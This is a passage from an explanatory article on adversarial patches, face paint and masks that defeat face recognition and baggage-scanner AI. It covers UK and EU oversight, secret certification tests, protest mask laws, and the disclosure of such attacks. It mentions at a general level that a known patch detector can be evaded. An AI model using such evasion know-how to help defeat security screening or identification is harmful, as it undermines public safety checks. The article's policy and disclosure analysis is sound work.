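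Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought a later challenge after a Metropolitan Police system mistook Thompson for his brother. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that the High Court dismissed the challenge in April 2026, finding that the force's revised policy placed enough limits on the technology.

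The government now plans a law. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes a new regulator with the power to pause deployments, and a rule that police forces must show through independent tests that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. Those tests concern errors on ordinary passers-by, so a system could pass them and still miss anyone in an adversarial mask. The article mentions no test with people trying to evade recognition, though the regulator will also consult on a code of practice, which could include one.

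The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations in August 2026. The concerns Biometric Update reports from the audits are about data protection and differences in accuracy between groups.

US agencies have published many test results, but apparently none from tests of adversarial patches at a working checkpoint. The covert tests of 2018 and 2019 used impostors rather than patches, and tested border officers at least as much as the software. No public federal rule appears to require airports or police forces to test face recognition against patches. Agencies in both countries may run such tests in secret.

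### Why certifiers keep their tests secret

Aviation security authorities treat secrecy as part of the protection. The European list of certified baggage software gives no detection rates. US regulations classify performance and test data from screening equipment as sensitive security information, and the EU leaves its detection requirements out of its public aviation rules.

If a certifier announced that it tested only with blades above a certain length, a smuggler would choose a shorter one. A full list of the adversarial objects in a test would likewise reveal which shapes and materials the testers had left out.

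But secrecy also means that airport passengers, and researchers who might find a weakness, can't tell whether a certified system withstood adversarial objects or was never tested against them. In its tests of presentation attack detection, NIST published the error rates for every attack but kept most of the attack types secret. A certifier could at least state whether its tests include adversarial objects, which would help an attacker very little.

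The AI Act affects baggage scanners indirectly. It amended the EU's aviation security regulation so that future technical rules for security equipment with AI must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. This amendment has applied since 27 July under the EU's 2026 changes. The amendment places no direct duty on scanner makers, so any requirement to withstand adversarial objects will depend on those technical rules.

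### Privacy tool or means of evasion?

Borsukiewicz and colleagues present their face paint as protection against mass surveillance, for people photographed in public by strangers or cameras. They wanted a design that anyone could paint without special equipment. They still call the wearer "the attacker", the usual term in security research.

The argument for such tools is that people who can be identified may be harmed as a result. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025) describes protesters who fear that employers will learn their politics, or whose immigration status is insecure. British police kept 66 records of a peaceful elderly campaigner's attendance at protests, and the European Court of Human Rights found that holding them indefinitely violated his privacy. Russia used live face recognition to track down a peaceful protester, and Hungary has used it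 against people attending Budapest Pride.

The head of Britain's Metropolitan Police has said the force has not used live recognition at protests, according to Whetton. But the man who brought the case against South Wales Police believed its cameras had captured him at a protest. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that twelve rights groups want the new law to keep live recognition away from protests. The government also plans to use the technology for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. That would give some protesters another reason to hide from the cameras.

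Police and ministers stress the opposite risk. The College of Policing's *Face coverings and pyrotechnics at protests* warns that some protesters cover their faces to intimidate others and avoid prosecution. Dal Babu, a former Metropolitan Police chief superintendent, told GB News (*Protesters who climb on national memorials to face prison*) that some demonstrators wear masks to attack police anonymously. Both refer to ordinary face coverings, but the same concern would apply to any adversarial pattern that defeated face recognition.

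Supporters of live recognition can cite the Metropolitan Police, which credits it with 962 arrests in a year. Critics can cite Hampshire, where police scanned 406,001 faces over a year and recorded 26 arrests, about one for every 15,600 faces. Nearly everyone a pattern would hide from such a camera is therefore someone the police are not looking for, but police use the cameras to find the few they are looking for.

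The dispute also rests on the assumption that the patterns work. In the physical test of face paint, ten models still recognised people with an average accuracy of 80%. A protester who relied on the paint might take a risk they would otherwise have avoided and still be identified.

### Does a mask ban cover a pattern?

The new offence in England and Wales took effect on 29 June 2026, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026). Under the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it applies to anyone who wears or otherwise uses an item that conceals their own or another person's identity in a designated area. An officer ranked inspector or above can designate an area for up to 48 hours if police reasonably believe that a protest there is likely to involve crime, or already has, and that designation would help to prevent or control it. The maximum penalty is a month in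 prison, a £1,000 fine or both. People who cover their faces for health, religious or work reasons are exempt, but there is no exemption for privacy.

Police already had the power to order people in certain areas to remove face coverings. The government complained that some people complied, then moved to another part of the crowd and covered up again. Opponents think the new offence goes too far. Liberty argues in *Protest rights* that many people can protest safely only with their faces covered, and Whetton points out that violence is rare at British protests. Of nearly 500 arrests at a pro-Palestinian protest in October 2025, only one was for common assault.

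An adversarial face mask would fall under the offence as easily as any other mask. A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector probably would not, because people nearby can still see the wearer's face. With patterned spectacles or face paint, an officer might recognise the wearer when the software does not, and it is unclear whether a court would treat that as concealing an identity. It is also unclear whether paint would count as an "item". The government's factsheet gives a face covering as its example and does not cover make-up, patterns or concealment from software. No court appears to have decided these questions.

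The older power may cover such patterns more easily. According to Whetton, it lets an officer order someone to remove an item if the officer reasonably believes they are wearing it only or mainly to hide their identity. Because that test concerns the wearer's purpose, spectacles designed to defeat face recognition could meet it even if they failed, whereas the new offence requires an item that does conceal someone's identity.

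Human rights law could protect some designs. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over a woman convicted for wearing a balaclava in support of the punk group Pussy Riot, because the Russian court had ignored the balaclava's symbolic meaning. Face paint that carried a political message might have a similar defence, but a pattern chosen by computer only for its effectiveness against recognition systems would have a weaker claim to be expression.

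Other places have banned masks during unrest, including Italy in 1975 and Hong Kong and France in 2019. In the US, the rules vary by state.

### Publishing an attack

Adversarial patches do not fit well into the usual routine for disclosing software flaws, in which a researcher warns the company, waits for a fix and then publishes. A patch computed on public models may also work on products the researcher has never tested, so there may be no obvious company to warn. There is also no quick fix, because the maker may have to retrain the model or add a defence that a later patch can evade.

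Researchers have disclosed weaknesses in different ways. In the baggage attack study, they warned two suppliers and published the scans. In the study of 3D-printed face pieces, they protected the manufacturers by not linking results to devices, but this also meant buyers could not tell which device had accepted 30% of the wearers and which 70%.

The strongest argument for publication is that defenders need attacks to train and test against. The baggage detectors improved this way, and anyone who relies on the patch detector SAC would want to know that an attacker who knows how it works can get past it. Certified defences don't depend on secrecy.

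Publication also helps attackers, and a method stays useful to them longer than a finished pattern does. This was true of the early clothing patterns, but the method behind them has been public for years, so withholding it now would achieve little. There is a stronger case for withholding a ready-to-print pattern that defeats a named product still in use, at least until the product's maker and the agencies that bought it have had time to respond.
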